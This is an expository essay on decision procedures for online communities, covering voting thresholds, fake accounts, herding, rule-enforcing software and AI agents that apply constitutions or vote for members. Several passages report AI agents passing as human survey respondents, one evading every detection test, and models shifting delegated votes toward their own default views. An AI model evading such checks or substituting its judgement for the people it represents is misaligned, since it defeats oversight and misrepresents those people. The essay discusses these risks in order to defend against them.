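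Using the same threshold for both kinds of decision closes this loophole. Barbera and Jackson show why, for a vote held when everybody already knows which side they are on. If a proposal has enough support to pass, its supporters don't need a new rule, and if it doesn't, they are too few to adopt one. This argument doesn't cover rule changes made earlier, when people know only roughly how often they will agree with others.

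Members can use such changes to take power from each other. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies voters who want to win as many future votes as possible and use the current rule to decide whether to replace it. Under Rae's assumptions, majority rule on a five-member board gives each member their way 69% of the time. Any three members have enough votes to exclude the other two, and each of the three would then get their way 75% of the time. Gafni proves that in one version of the model, where indifferent voters may support a change, only a dictatorship is safe from replacement.

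Real members also care about fairness and who might leave, so few communities will go that far. But the example is a good reason to require more than a simple majority to remove anyone's vote.

A higher threshold for constitutional changes doesn't guarantee stability either. Suppose ordinary proposals need a simple majority and rule changes need two-thirds. If 150 of the 200 members each favour 40% of proposals and the other 50 each favour 90%, the cautious 150 would do better if ordinary proposals needed about 120 yes votes, and they have enough votes to make that change. Gafni raises the more practical objection that whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule can make the higher rule ineffective. In the chat community, a simple majority that could appoint administrators might choose one who ignores the two-thirds rule, so the community should protect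 those appointments too.

The opposite danger is *locking in the founders' choices*. A founder might require 90% of the vote to change the rules, and members who joined years later would then need 90% to lower that threshold. In *How to Amend a Constitution?*, Abramowitz and colleagues warn that people can come to see rules that are too hard to change as less legitimate, or even revolt. Members of online communities who revolt usually do so by moving to a new server.

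Their earlier paper, *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020), offers a partial remedy by requiring a change of threshold to pass under both the old rule and the new one. Raising the threshold from a half to 90% would therefore take 90% support. California's Proposition 39 would have failed this test, since its 53.4% support was below the 55% threshold it set. The test restrains founders only if they have to win a vote, and it doesn't help members who inherit a rule that almost everyone once supported. A community can add a review date, such as two years after the founding, when the amendment rule lapses unless a simple majority renews it. Opponents could use the review to weaken protections for minorities, so it is best to hold it only once, while the rules are still new.

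For later changes, the chat community could keep the two-thirds threshold, let any 20 members propose an amendment, and require two votes a month apart. The second vote makes an amendment harder to pass without letting a smaller minority block it.

### Choosing the first procedure

A group with no procedure can't just vote on one, because it would first have to agree how to count that vote, as Python's developers found. Abramowitz and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having members agree on principles instead. The voting rule must always give a decision, treat members alike and never reject a proposal because it gained support. It must also never accept two incompatible proposals, which rules out any threshold of half or less. The group starts with a simple majority, which needs the fewest yes votes of the remaining rules.

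Members can then raise the threshold if enough of them agree. Suppose 60 of the 200 want a simple majority, 40 want 60%, 70 want two-thirds and 30 want 75%. Then 140 members, or 70%, support raising the threshold to 60%, so the change passes under both the old rule and the new one. Only 100 members, or 50%, support raising it further to two-thirds, so the threshold stays at 60%.

People still have to agree on the principles. Someone who wants unanimity can reject the principle that favours requiring the fewest yes votes, and the paper acknowledges that unanimity could replace it. The paper also assumes that everyone knows who the members are. But people may find it easier to agree on principles than on numbers, especially before they know what will be proposed.

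Most chat communities already have a founder with all the permissions, so the practical first step is for the founder to announce a temporary procedure. For example, members could decide by simple majority for three months, solely to choose a permanent procedure. Starting from an existing text also helps. In his checklist for the University of Colorado Boulder, Schneider describes sharing a widely used code of conduct, the Contributor Covenant, at a group's first meeting and inviting everyone to edit it. *The Constitutions of Web3* (2024), which covers blockchain organisations, recommends writing the founding document early and keeping it short enough that more than half the community would read it.

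### When the answers contradict each other

Even with a sound procedure for each question, a community can make a set of decisions it can't carry out. Suppose 90 members vote on Friday adverts and two related questions.

| Voters | Allow adverts? | If there are adverts, does the community need two more moderators? | Recruit two more moderators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
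| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 60–30 | Yes, 60–30 | No, 60–30 |

Every voter's answers are consistent, yet the community has allowed adverts, decided that adverts require two more moderators, and refused to recruit them. This is the doctrinal paradox, as in the earlier example of a jury whose verdict contradicted its reasons. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can avoid it in every case if it treats all voters alike and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

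Voting on the questions one at a time avoids the contradiction but gives power to whoever sets the order. If members vote on the first two questions and let those answers decide the third, they get adverts and two new moderators. If they vote on recruitment first, it fails, and the 30 members who think adverts need more moderators then turn against adverts, which lose by 60 to 30.

It is usually better to put complete options on one ballot: a ban on adverts, adverts with two more moderators, and adverts with the current team. Suppose the first group ranks the current-team option last, the second ranks the ban last, and the third ranks the ban first and adverts with two more moderators second. Adverts with two more moderators then beat each alternative by 60 to 30. A ballot with several options can still produce a cycle, but it can't produce a result that nobody could carry out.

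Bundling unrelated questions can also defeat a package whose parts each have majority support. If 90 people vote on a three-part package and a different group of 18 opposes each part, every part has 72 supporters. But if voters reject any package that contains something they oppose, only 36 support the whole.

A community should combine questions into one proposal only when the answer to one depends on another. Whoever drafts the ballot can check this by listing every possible combination of results. Three yes-or-no questions, for example, have eight. If members couldn't carry out one of the combinations, the questions belong in a single proposal.

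## Protecting the result from duplicate accounts, recruited voters and herding

A community can choose its threshold, jury size and ballot well and still get a result its members didn't want. One person may vote from several accounts, or one side may recruit allies who would otherwise have stayed away. People may also copy the early votes, so that 40 votes reflect the judgement of only a few members. How much damage each of these problems does depends on the procedure.

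### What ten fake accounts can do

An account that pretends to belong to someone else is a "sockpuppet", and using many of them to sway a result is a "Sybil attack". Suppose 40 of the chat community's 200 members vote on Friday adverts, and the proposal fails by 18 votes to 22. If one supporter also votes from five fake accounts, it passes by 23 to 22.

A random jury is much harder to attack because most of the fake accounts are not selected. If 90 of the 200 members (45%) favour the adverts, a jury of seven approves them with probability 0.39. Adding ten fake accounts brings the supporters to 100 of 210 accounts, but raises the probability of approval only to 0.45. To raise it to 0.9, the attacker would need about 200 fakes, as many as there are real members.

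This protection disappears if jurors volunteer, because the fakes always do.

| How the community finds seven jurors | Chance of approval, no fakes | With ten fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, everyone serves | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Random draw, half of the real members decline | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Draw from 40 real volunteers and any fakes | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Draw from 20 real volunteers and any fakes | 0.37 | 0.80 |

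An attacker can also resubmit a failed proposal until a jury approves it. Even without fake accounts, at least one of three separate juries approves the adverts 77% of the time, so a community that uses juries should require a wait of several months before anyone can bring back a failed proposal.

A supermajority rule makes it harder for fake votes to pass a proposal but easier for them to block one. If a proposal has 18 real votes in favour and 22 against, a supporter needs five fake votes to pass it under a simple majority rule and 26 under a two-thirds rule. If it has 40 real votes in favour and 10 against, an opponent needs 30 fake votes to block it under a simple majority rule but only 11 under a two-thirds rule.

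Consensus is the method most exposed to duplicate accounts. If any member can block a proposal, one fake account can stop something that every real member wants, and requiring a second objector only means that the attacker needs two accounts. Requiring a valid reason for an objection helps more, because someone with ten accounts still has to find a good argument. A person who closes the discussion by weighing the arguments can also ignore ten copies of the same one.

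### How cheap fake accounts have become

Where accounts cost almost nothing, fakes can outnumber real participants. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined an open system for rating AI agents that runs on several blockchains. Its only built-in defence stops an agent from reviewing itself under the same identity. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts shared a source of money, which was between 59% and 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains they studied. On two of these, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left most of the affected agents with none. Shared funding is strong evidence of a common owner, but not proof.

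AI also lets one person run many accounts with different writing styles. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Running many agents isn't cheating there, but the figure shows how easily one person can do it.

Researchers have so far measured AI agents posing as people in surveys rather than in community votes. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that adding 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have flipped the predicted outcome in seven major national polls before the 2024 American election. This shows that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone has carried one out or how common such agents are. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*,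 Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested respondents on seven platforms for signs of AI, such as typing unnaturally or following instructions in invisible text. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 payment, so nobody would run it for the money. But someone who wants to win a vote might pay $62 for ten votes.

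The nearest case in a community involved editing rather than voting. In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers who check new articles soon recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account then confirmed that it was an AI agent. Those volunteers had whole articles to judge from, but a vote consisting of one click, or of the words "support, as above", would give them almost no evidence.

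### Deciding which accounts may vote

The simplest defence is a minimum *account age*. The community should measure it from the day the proposal appears, so that nobody can vote with accounts created in response. A one-month minimum would stop someone from voting with ten accounts opened yesterday, but not with ten opened last year and kept in reserve. It would also exclude every real newcomer, even when the proposal is about newcomers and would affect them most.

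A *contribution requirement* means an attacker has to do some work for each fake account. Zhang and colleagues cite Slashdot and Stack Overflow, where users earn points that unlock greater powers. For the chat community, the requirement might be 20 messages over at least three months. This excludes members who read everything but seldom write. It is also a weaker barrier than it used to be, because an AI agent can produce 20 passable messages in minutes. Spreading the messages over several months helps a little, because the attacker has to plan ahead.

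Another approach is to judge accounts by how they vote. Community Notes, the system through which volunteers on the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts, filters out raters who consistently disagree with the final decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran its published code on simulated ratings. The filter worked while saboteurs were rare, but it failed once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, because they had shifted the consensus and no longer disagreed with it. Real saboteurs may be less consistent than simulated ones. But this kind of filter also removes honest members who are often in the minority, which is another reason for a small community to avoid it.

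With *vouching*, an existing member has to confirm that a new account belongs to a real person who has no other account. This shuts out people who don't know anyone in the community and may gradually fill it with friends of friends. The community must also limit who can vouch, because if every account can vouch for one new account each month, a single fake can become 16 in four months. Only people who have been members for at least a year should be able to vouch, and they should lose that right if an account they vouched for turns out to be fake.

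A community of 200 can reasonably require a month of membership before voting, but let newer members vote if two long-standing members vouch for them.

### Recruited voters

None of these rules stops a member from recruiting real people. Suppose the vote on adverts stands at 18 to 22, and a supporter privately messages 20 friends who haven't voted, 15 of whom agree with the proposal. If all 20 vote, it passes by 33 to 27. If the moderators had instead reminded everybody, and 20 more members had voted in the same proportion as the first 40, it would have failed by 27 to 33. Turnout is 60 in both cases, and every vote comes from a real member.

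Wikipedia's editors discourage selective recruitment, which they call *canvassing*, but they don't object to publicity in general. Wikipedia's page on publicising discussions advises editors to post notices in suitable places, write them in plain English, record where they posted them, and have someone uninvolved close the discussion. It also warns against inappropriate messages to individual users. The record of postings lets others check whether the notices reached both sides.

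Such rules can keep out the people who know most. Willison (2008) complained that Wikipedia's policy seemed designed to discourage subject experts in favour of "process gnomes", the regulars who follow its internal procedures. If the chat community votes on closing the #chess channel, the 12 members who use it should hear about the vote, even though nearly all of them will oppose it. A neutral notice in #chess is fair if everyone else gets the same notice.

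Recruiting voters may do less harm than it seems to. Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model*, summarise an earlier study of 158,000 Wikipedia deletion debates, which found that recruiting made groups biased but didn't lower the quality of their decisions. That study treated a decision as bad if editors later recreated a deleted article or nominated a surviving one for deletion again. Wikipedia's closers can discount weak arguments, a protection that a plain vote count lacks.

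### Whether early votes sway later ones

*Herding* means following earlier voters instead of one's own judgement. Mayfield and Black found a pattern that looks like herding in 369,592 deletion debates from 2005 to 2018. Overall, 63.9% of debates ended in deletion, compared with 84.5% of those where the first vote was to delete. Debates ended with a decision to keep the article 20.7% of the time overall, but 62.2% of the time when the first vote was to keep it.

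Mayfield and Black point out that these differences don't prove that voters copied each other, because a good article both attracts early keep votes and deserves to survive. Independent voters can produce the same pattern. Suppose 60 of 100 nominated articles are bad and 40 are good, and the group always decides correctly. Each voter independently votes to delete 90% of the bad articles and 20% of the good ones. The first vote is then to delete for 54 bad articles and 8 good ones. Of those 62 articles, 87% are eventually deleted, compared with 60% of all nominated articles.

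Studies of the sequence of votes on Wikipedia have reached different conclusions. Dario Taraborelli and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia found in 2010 that later votes in deletion debates tended to follow the early ones, though Mayfield and Black note that this may only reflect the quality of the articles. In elections for administrators, the first few votes strongly predict the result, but Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg's *Governance in Social Media* (2010) found that the order of a given set of early support and oppose votes mostly didn't matter. Linda Wang's *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates* (2023) tested whether voters in deletion debates become more likely to agree with the majority as it grows, and its preliminary results suggest some "anti-herding", especially in longer debates. But debates may be long because people disagree, and editors who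 agree with a clear majority may not bother to vote.

Experiments can separate influence from quality. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave random Reddit posts a single upvote or downvote. An upvote raised the average final score and a downvote lowered it. But a Reddit vote, unlike a vote on one proposal, also affects which posts people see, so an early upvote may have brought more readers as well as more imitation.

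*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) reports on a test of whether the reviewer who opens a discussion influences its outcome. At ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, the researchers arranged for a more favourable reviewer to open the discussion of some papers and a less favourable one to open others. They found no significant difference in how many papers the conference accepted from each group. The reviewers had all scored the papers before the discussion began, which probably made them harder to sway.

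Late voters may still add less than early ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, analysed the written reasons for 198,275 votes in 4,003 Wikipedia administrator elections from 2003 to 2013. Between the first and last voter in an election, deferential phrases such as "per above" rose by 0.12 standard deviations and references to evidence fell by 0.08. Both changes are small, but they persisted when the researchers allowed for differences between voters and between elections, so lazier people voting late doesn't fully explain them.

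The size of the lead doesn't seem to be the cause. On the researchers' combined measure, the drop in substance was steeper in close elections (0.45) than in landslides (0.25). The drop also disappeared once they accounted for how much earlier voters had written, which suggests that late voters defer because others have already made the relevant points. Reading the evidence, agreeing with it and writing "per above" is legitimate, but Chen and colleagues can't distinguish voters who did this from those who read nothing. Administrators chosen in elections with more deference were no less active and no more likely to lose the role for misconduct. Still, 80 votes in favour may represent far fewer than 80 independent checks of the candidate.

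### Secret ballots and hidden totals

A community can hide who voted for what, how the count stands, or both. A *secret ballot* protects members who fear annoying a friend or a moderator. It also weakens recruitment, because the recruiter can't check whether friends voted as they promised. But nobody can see whether the same ten accounts always vote together, and a losing candidate doesn't learn why people objected. Wikipedia's administrator elections publish the names of the voters but not their choices.

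Hiding the running total, as on LambdaMOO and in Debian, makes it harder to copy the majority or to work out how many fake votes a proposal still needs, but it doesn't stop late voters from deferring to what others have written. To address this, Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to commit to their own reasons before seeing anyone else's, or to mark whether they are adding new evidence or endorsing an earlier comment.

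Hiding the total can make it harder for members to find the good options among many. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016), some participants could see earlier votes on a set of explanations, while others voted independently. Visible votes concentrated support on fewer explanations, which seems to have helped people find the good ones. So if the chat community is collecting 50 ideas for an event, it could show the votes while members draw up a shortlist and hide them for the final choice.

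Software could also correct for herding after votes are cast. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) gives less weight to votes that follow the majority and more to those that oppose it. This is reasonable for ranking answers on a website, but members would be unlikely to accept it in a binding vote, where someone could make their vote count for more by waiting until the other side was ahead.

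Inviting jurors at random protects against duplicate accounts, recruited voters and herding, because an attacker can't choose who votes and jurors can vote in private. But a jury of seven excludes the other 193 of the 200 members from each decision, including people who know the subject well or have the most to lose. Excluded members should at least be able to send the jury a statement.

### Checking a suspicious result

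An organiser can look for a few warning signs, all of which can have innocent causes.

| Sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late surge | Votes per day, and the share in favour before and after | Members who log in at weekends, or a reminder |
| Cluster of new accounts | Joining dates of voters and of all members | A proposal that matters to newcomers |
| Turnout far above normal | The last ten votes | An unusually divisive proposal |
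| Accounts that act together | Past votes, and who invited or vouched for them | Friends with similar views |

If one member in 20 joined in the last month and newcomers vote as readily as everybody else, a vote with 50 voters should include two or three newcomers. Ten or more would turn up by chance less than once in 5,000 such votes, which justifies a closer look but not a ban. Writing style is also weak evidence. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that software that compares style struggles when accounts have written little, and that some people have legitimate reasons for a second account. Repetitive posting proves even less, because people sometimes post like bots by hand, as *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) shows for Reddit.

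Even a good test will flag some real people as fake. If the chat community could use the survey researchers' tests, and they wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, about five of the 200 members would be flagged even if there were no fakes. If ten of the 200 accounts were run by AI and the tests caught all ten, about a third of the flagged accounts would still belong to real people.

The organiser can often avoid accusing anyone by counting the votes again without the doubtful accounts. If a proposal passes by 60 to 22, it still passes without ten doubtful yes votes, so the result can stand while someone investigates. If it passes by 28 to 22, removing those ten votes reverses the result. The community should then suspend the result and hold the vote again among accounts that existed before the proposal, or give the question to a random jury. It needs to write this rule down in advance and run the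 same checks on every vote, or the organiser will be tempted to look for fakes only when they dislike the result.

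## Having software or an AI agent carry out the procedure

Even a fair vote changes nothing until somebody with the right permissions carries out the result. If the 200 members vote to rename #news but the only administrator dislikes the new name, the administrator can leave the old one in place. *Constitutional agents for online governance* (Schneider, 2026) describes a milder form of this problem at Social.coop, a democratically run server on the social network Mastodon. Its technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. A paid manager could dismiss people who don't do the work, but Social.coop relies on volunteers who receive small stipends.

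Software can carry out the result of a vote directly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts Tezos and Polkadot, where the result of a vote triggers the change in the code, with Bitcoin and Ethereum, where people may use votes to coordinate but nothing enforces the result.

### How PolicyKit runs a jury

PolicyKit automatically enforces a community's rules on ordinary platforms such as Slack, Reddit and Discord. The community writes each rule as a short Python program with six functions. Zhang and colleagues give the code for the three-member jury that decides on new channel names.

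| Function | What it does under this rule |
|---|---|
| Filter | Picks out channel renamings and ignores everything else |
| Initialize | Draws three members at random and stores their names |
| Check | Passes the proposal at two yes votes, or fails it after two days without them |
| Notify | Asks the jurors to discuss the name and vote |
| Pass | Renames the channel |
| Fail | Does nothing |

Suppose Dana renames #news to #announcements. Slack makes the change at once, and PolicyKit detects it. The `filter` function recognises a renaming, and `initialize` draws Ana, Ben and Cleo as jurors. The `check` function runs straight away because some rules can settle a proposal without asking anyone, but this one needs votes. PolicyKit therefore changes the name back to #news, and `notify` messages the jurors, who vote by adding an emoji to the message. PolicyKit repeats `check` at intervals. Once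 Ana and Ben have voted yes, `pass` renames the channel to #announcements again.

Reversing the action during the vote works well for names but less well for messages, which people may read before the software removes them. When Zhang and colleagues looked at Facebook Groups, it did not let outside software delete posts.

Code also settles questions that the written rule leaves open, sometimes in ways members wouldn't expect. The check counts only yes votes, so if Ana and Ben both vote no, the proposal stays open for the full two days. The draw includes every member, so Dana has a 1.5% chance of sitting on the jury for this proposal.

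Sometimes the code contradicts the written rule. The description of PolicyKit's sample program for expense claims requires three yes votes for quick approval, but the code accepts two. Only two people may vote, so no claim could get quick approval under the written rule. Another sample runs a five-minute vote on Discord and announces that the proposal has passed if anyone votes yes, however many people vote no. Members who can't read Python would have trouble spotting either problem.

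PolicyKit offers two safeguards against such mistakes. It logs every action, along with whether the action passed and which rule decided it, so members can trace a wrong result and reverse it. A community can also try out a rule by leaving pass and fail empty. The program then draws jurors and counts votes as usual, but only records the result. After a month, members can read the log and decide whether the rule should take effect.

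Neither safeguard binds the administrator who installed PolicyKit, since that person can withdraw its access at any time. Whoever runs the server that hosts PolicyKit has similar power. Zhang and colleagues reply that administrators could always ignore the rules or delete the community anyway. That is true, but PolicyKit carries out decisions by default, so an administrator who wants to block one has to switch something off. That is much harder to pass off as a delay than doing nothing, which is all it takes to block a decision without the software.

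### Replacing code with forms

Writing rules in PolicyKit requires programming. Pika splits procedures into ready-made parts, lets people who can't program fill in forms, and then generates the PolicyKit code. Wang and colleagues tested it with 10 non-programmers who had experience running communities, and with 7 programmers.

Both groups, programmers and non-programmers, had to write two rules. The first required a consensus vote whenever someone invited a new person to a private channel. The second started a ranked election for administrators whenever someone posted a command followed by the candidates' names. Nine of the ten non-programmers completed the first rule. One of the ten then had to leave, and seven of the remaining nine completed the second. The programmers also wrote one of the two rules, chosen at random, in code.

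| Average time in minutes | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Non-programmers using forms (successful attempts) | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Programmers using forms | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Programmers writing code | 19.9 | 21.6 |

The programmers rated Pika 75.85 and PolicyKit 35.45 on a standard 100-point usability scale. Wang and colleagues report that all six programmers finished both tasks with the forms, though they recruited seven.

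Every programmer used the forms first and wrote code second. This order probably made the coding faster, because they had already learned the basic concepts. They could also copy from an example and didn't have to debug their code. On the other hand, they wrote the code later in a session that lasted about 95 minutes, and only four of the seven already knew the basics of PolicyKit. Someone who used PolicyKit every week would be faster. Even so, the forms were about five times as fast, and the order alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

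Volunteers from governance mailing lists and a computer science department took part in the study over video calls and were given rules to program. The study shows that people can turn a given rule into a working program in a few minutes. It did not test whether they would choose good rules, or what would happen once a real community had to follow them.

The non-programmers also proposed more than 25 rules. Pika could express most of them, though some needed new parts. It couldn't handle rules that depend on an ongoing condition rather than an event. One participant wanted an election if a channel's administrator had been inactive for a month, but Pika responds only when someone does something, so inactivity can't trigger a rule. Another wanted to remove anyone with more than ten warnings. That rule is easier to support because the eleventh warning is an event. Wang and colleagues planned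 to add regular checks for such conditions. Without them, someone has to notice the administrator's inactivity and call the election.

### An agent that reads the constitution

Schneider used to argue that online communities need to run on fixed software of this kind, or the people who can run a server will gradually gain power. Communities would combine modules, such as one for elections and one for juries. In February 2026 he reluctantly explained that he had changed his mind because modules had proved hard to build and few communities had adopted them. Fixed rules had also encouraged people to follow the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose, as happened in many blockchain organisations.

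Schneider drew an alternative from two developments. The AI company Anthropic was guiding its chatbot Claude with a "constitution" of nearly 30,000 words of readable prose. People were also letting AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, manage their computers from plain instructions, though often with chaotic results. He now proposes "constitutional agents", which would have an administrator's permissions and apply rules that a community writes in ordinary language. The text can set exact thresholds, but it can also describe the community's values, which the agent can use when the rules don't cover a case.

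*Govbot* (Schneider, 2026) presents an early prototype that works on Mastodon and Slack. A language model reads the community's constitution, works out which process applies and who may decide, and chooses the next step. Ordinary programs count votes, calculate dates and make random draws, since these tasks have exact answers that anyone can check. For a proposal to rename a channel, the model would find the jury rule and the number of jurors, one program would draw the names, and others would set the deadline and count the votes. The model would then apply the rule to the count and either rename the channel or leave it unchanged. A log records the model's reasoning, the passages it relied on and the calculations.

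Govbot came with sample rules that draw on Social.coop's bylaws. In *Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026), an ordinary proposal passes if more members agree than disagree. If anyone blocks it, the votes in favour must be at least nine times the disagreements and blocks combined. A proposal with seven people against it therefore needs eight supporters, or 63 if one of the seven blocks it.

Amendments need at least three times as many votes in favour as against, after ten days or more. There is no quorum, on the grounds that high thresholds serve a similar purpose. They don't serve it when hardly anyone votes, because one vote in favour and none against could amend the constitution. Under a literal reading of the rule, an amendment with no votes would also pass, since zero is three times zero.

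A fixed program would apply that rule exactly and adopt the amendment. A language model would probably identify this as a result members never intended, which is the best argument for Schneider's approach. But such a model can also disregard a strict rule that members wanted, and they may not find out whether it will apply the rule until a case comes up.

The exact tools add up votes correctly, but the result can still depend on how the model interprets a reply. Govbot's sample rules let members vote by replying to a thread. Suppose 30 people agree, 30 disagree and one writes, "Fine, as long as it's only Fridays." If the model counts that reply as agreement, the proposal passes. Otherwise it fails. Asking members to choose from fixed answers would prevent this problem but make voting less flexible.

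### Who controls the agent

Far more members can write and check rules in plain language than in Python, and probably more than with Pika's forms. Schneider acknowledges that language models carry biases from their training. He thinks a well-written constitution could compensate for these, though he offers no test of this. He also cites research by his colleagues suggesting that AI may not save much effort, because people end up managing the bots instead of the community.

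Schneider's sample rules let a two-thirds vote halt the agent or reverse what it has done, but they don't specify two-thirds of whom or who counts the vote. A community should name a person to count by hand, so that Govbot isn't counting a vote on its own actions.

As under PolicyKit, the server's administrator keeps ultimate technical control, but using an agent also lets other people affect the result. Whoever writes the agent's background instructions can shape every ruling. The company behind the model can update it, and the same constitution may then produce different decisions even though no member voted for a change. A community can avoid unexpected updates by running Govbot with a model on its own machine, but the machine's owner is then in charge, much like the owner of a bulletin board in the 1980s.

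*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that moderators who stop applying the rules themselves may gradually lose the knowledge of the community that helped them write good ones. Members may also start to word their rules to suit what the AI can apply. The paper predicts these effects but does not measure them. Moderators could guard against both by continuing to decide some cases themselves.

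A community can also test an agent before giving it any permissions. *Botender* (2025) presents a tool that lets members design a bot together, try its instructions on example cases, and look for wording that could have unintended effects. The chat community could run its agent on 30 old disputes, compare the rulings with what members think should have happened, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

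### Agents that vote for members

An agent could go further and cast members' votes. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen a personal AI delegate and letting the citizen decide how much freedom it has. Low turnout makes the idea attractive. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research on DAOs, the blockchain organisations that vote with tokens, in which participation averaged 6.3%. Agents could raise turnout by making it easier to vote, or concentrate power if a few sophisticated ones dominate. No DAO currently limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold.

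Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested how well models can stand in for voters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of 10,912 Americans who had reported their votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The profiles covered race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was only three points off. But Claude underestimated that share by 10.6 points among men and overestimated it by 3.5 points among women, which made the gender gap more than three times its real size.

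An accuracy of 85% is a poor guide to whether the result will be right, because the result also depends on which votes the agents get wrong. Suppose 110 of a community's 200 members would vote yes, and the members' agents get 30 votes wrong. If the errors are split evenly between the two sides, the count is still 110 to 90. If all 30 turn a yes into a no, the proposal loses by 80 to 120.

Asking Claude several times doesn't help, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people. Qi and colleagues also tried telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community. For Native American voters in 2020, this raised the error from 12 points to 26, although the sample included only 89 of them. This is a reason to doubt that careful wording can offset a model's bias, though predicting votes differs from applying a constitution. Removing gender from the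 profiles reduced Claude's largest error for men or women by 42%, but removing race raised its average error for racial groups by 42%.

AI agents may represent members better if given more personal information about them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier research in which models with richer context predicted individuals more accurately and with less group bias. A chat community could supply each member's past votes and messages, but whoever ran the agents would then have a file on everybody's opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that adding a model's predictions to a small sample of real answers gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted, although the predictions were still more accurate for people who were younger, liberal or college-educated.

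Even an agent that knows a member well needs instructions on whether to vote as the member would or as the member's interests require. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared these roles using 100 invented voters and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku). When the models judged the voters' long-term interests, their votes moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, and towards the model's own default opinion where experts disagree. Support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On disputed questions, GPT-4o's votes matched its default view 63% of the time when it voted as the voters would, and 83% when it voted for their long-term interests. The experiment can measure this shift, but because the voters were invented, it can't show which votes real people would have wanted.

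*Bit-politeia* (2026) proposes an online community whose members could take part only through an AI agent. The agent's first priority would be scientific and technological progress, followed by the community's prosperity. A member who disagreed with that ranking would still have to participate through the agent.

It is safer for the agent to summarise a proposal and fill in a draft ballot that counts only if the member confirms it. This still saves members most of the reading time.

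### Simulated jurors

Jurors are harder to replace, because they have to weigh evidence they haven't seen before. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked about 1,200 people how much more likely a confession made them to find a defendant guilty, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then answered as each of those people, based on sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. (The title refers to an earlier trial run, in which a model asked for realistic jurors supplied the manager from the television comedy *The Office*.)

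| Source of the estimate | Average error | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| The human group's own average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

The first row shows how far people's ratings were from their group's average. Someone who knew that average could have beaten all three models by guessing it for everybody, without using the profiles. Claude's lean is a more serious problem for a jury than scattered errors, because seven simulated jurors would share it and adding more wouldn't cancel it out. Stronger models released since then may do better. Harrington and Stillwell also improved an open model considerably by training it on the human answers, but a community would need many real jurors' decisions to do the same.

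The simulated jurors in this experiment didn't discuss cases together, and neither did those in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which tested how they respond to emotional statements by defendants. The second study found that simulated jurors, like people, tend to keep their early impressions, and it suggests using such juries to rehearse a trial. The chat community could likewise show simulated jurors a case file before seven members of the community read it. If several simulated jurors misunderstand a cropped screenshot, the organiser can add the missing messages. The real jurors shouldn't see the simulated verdicts, because they may follow them instead of judging the post for themselves.
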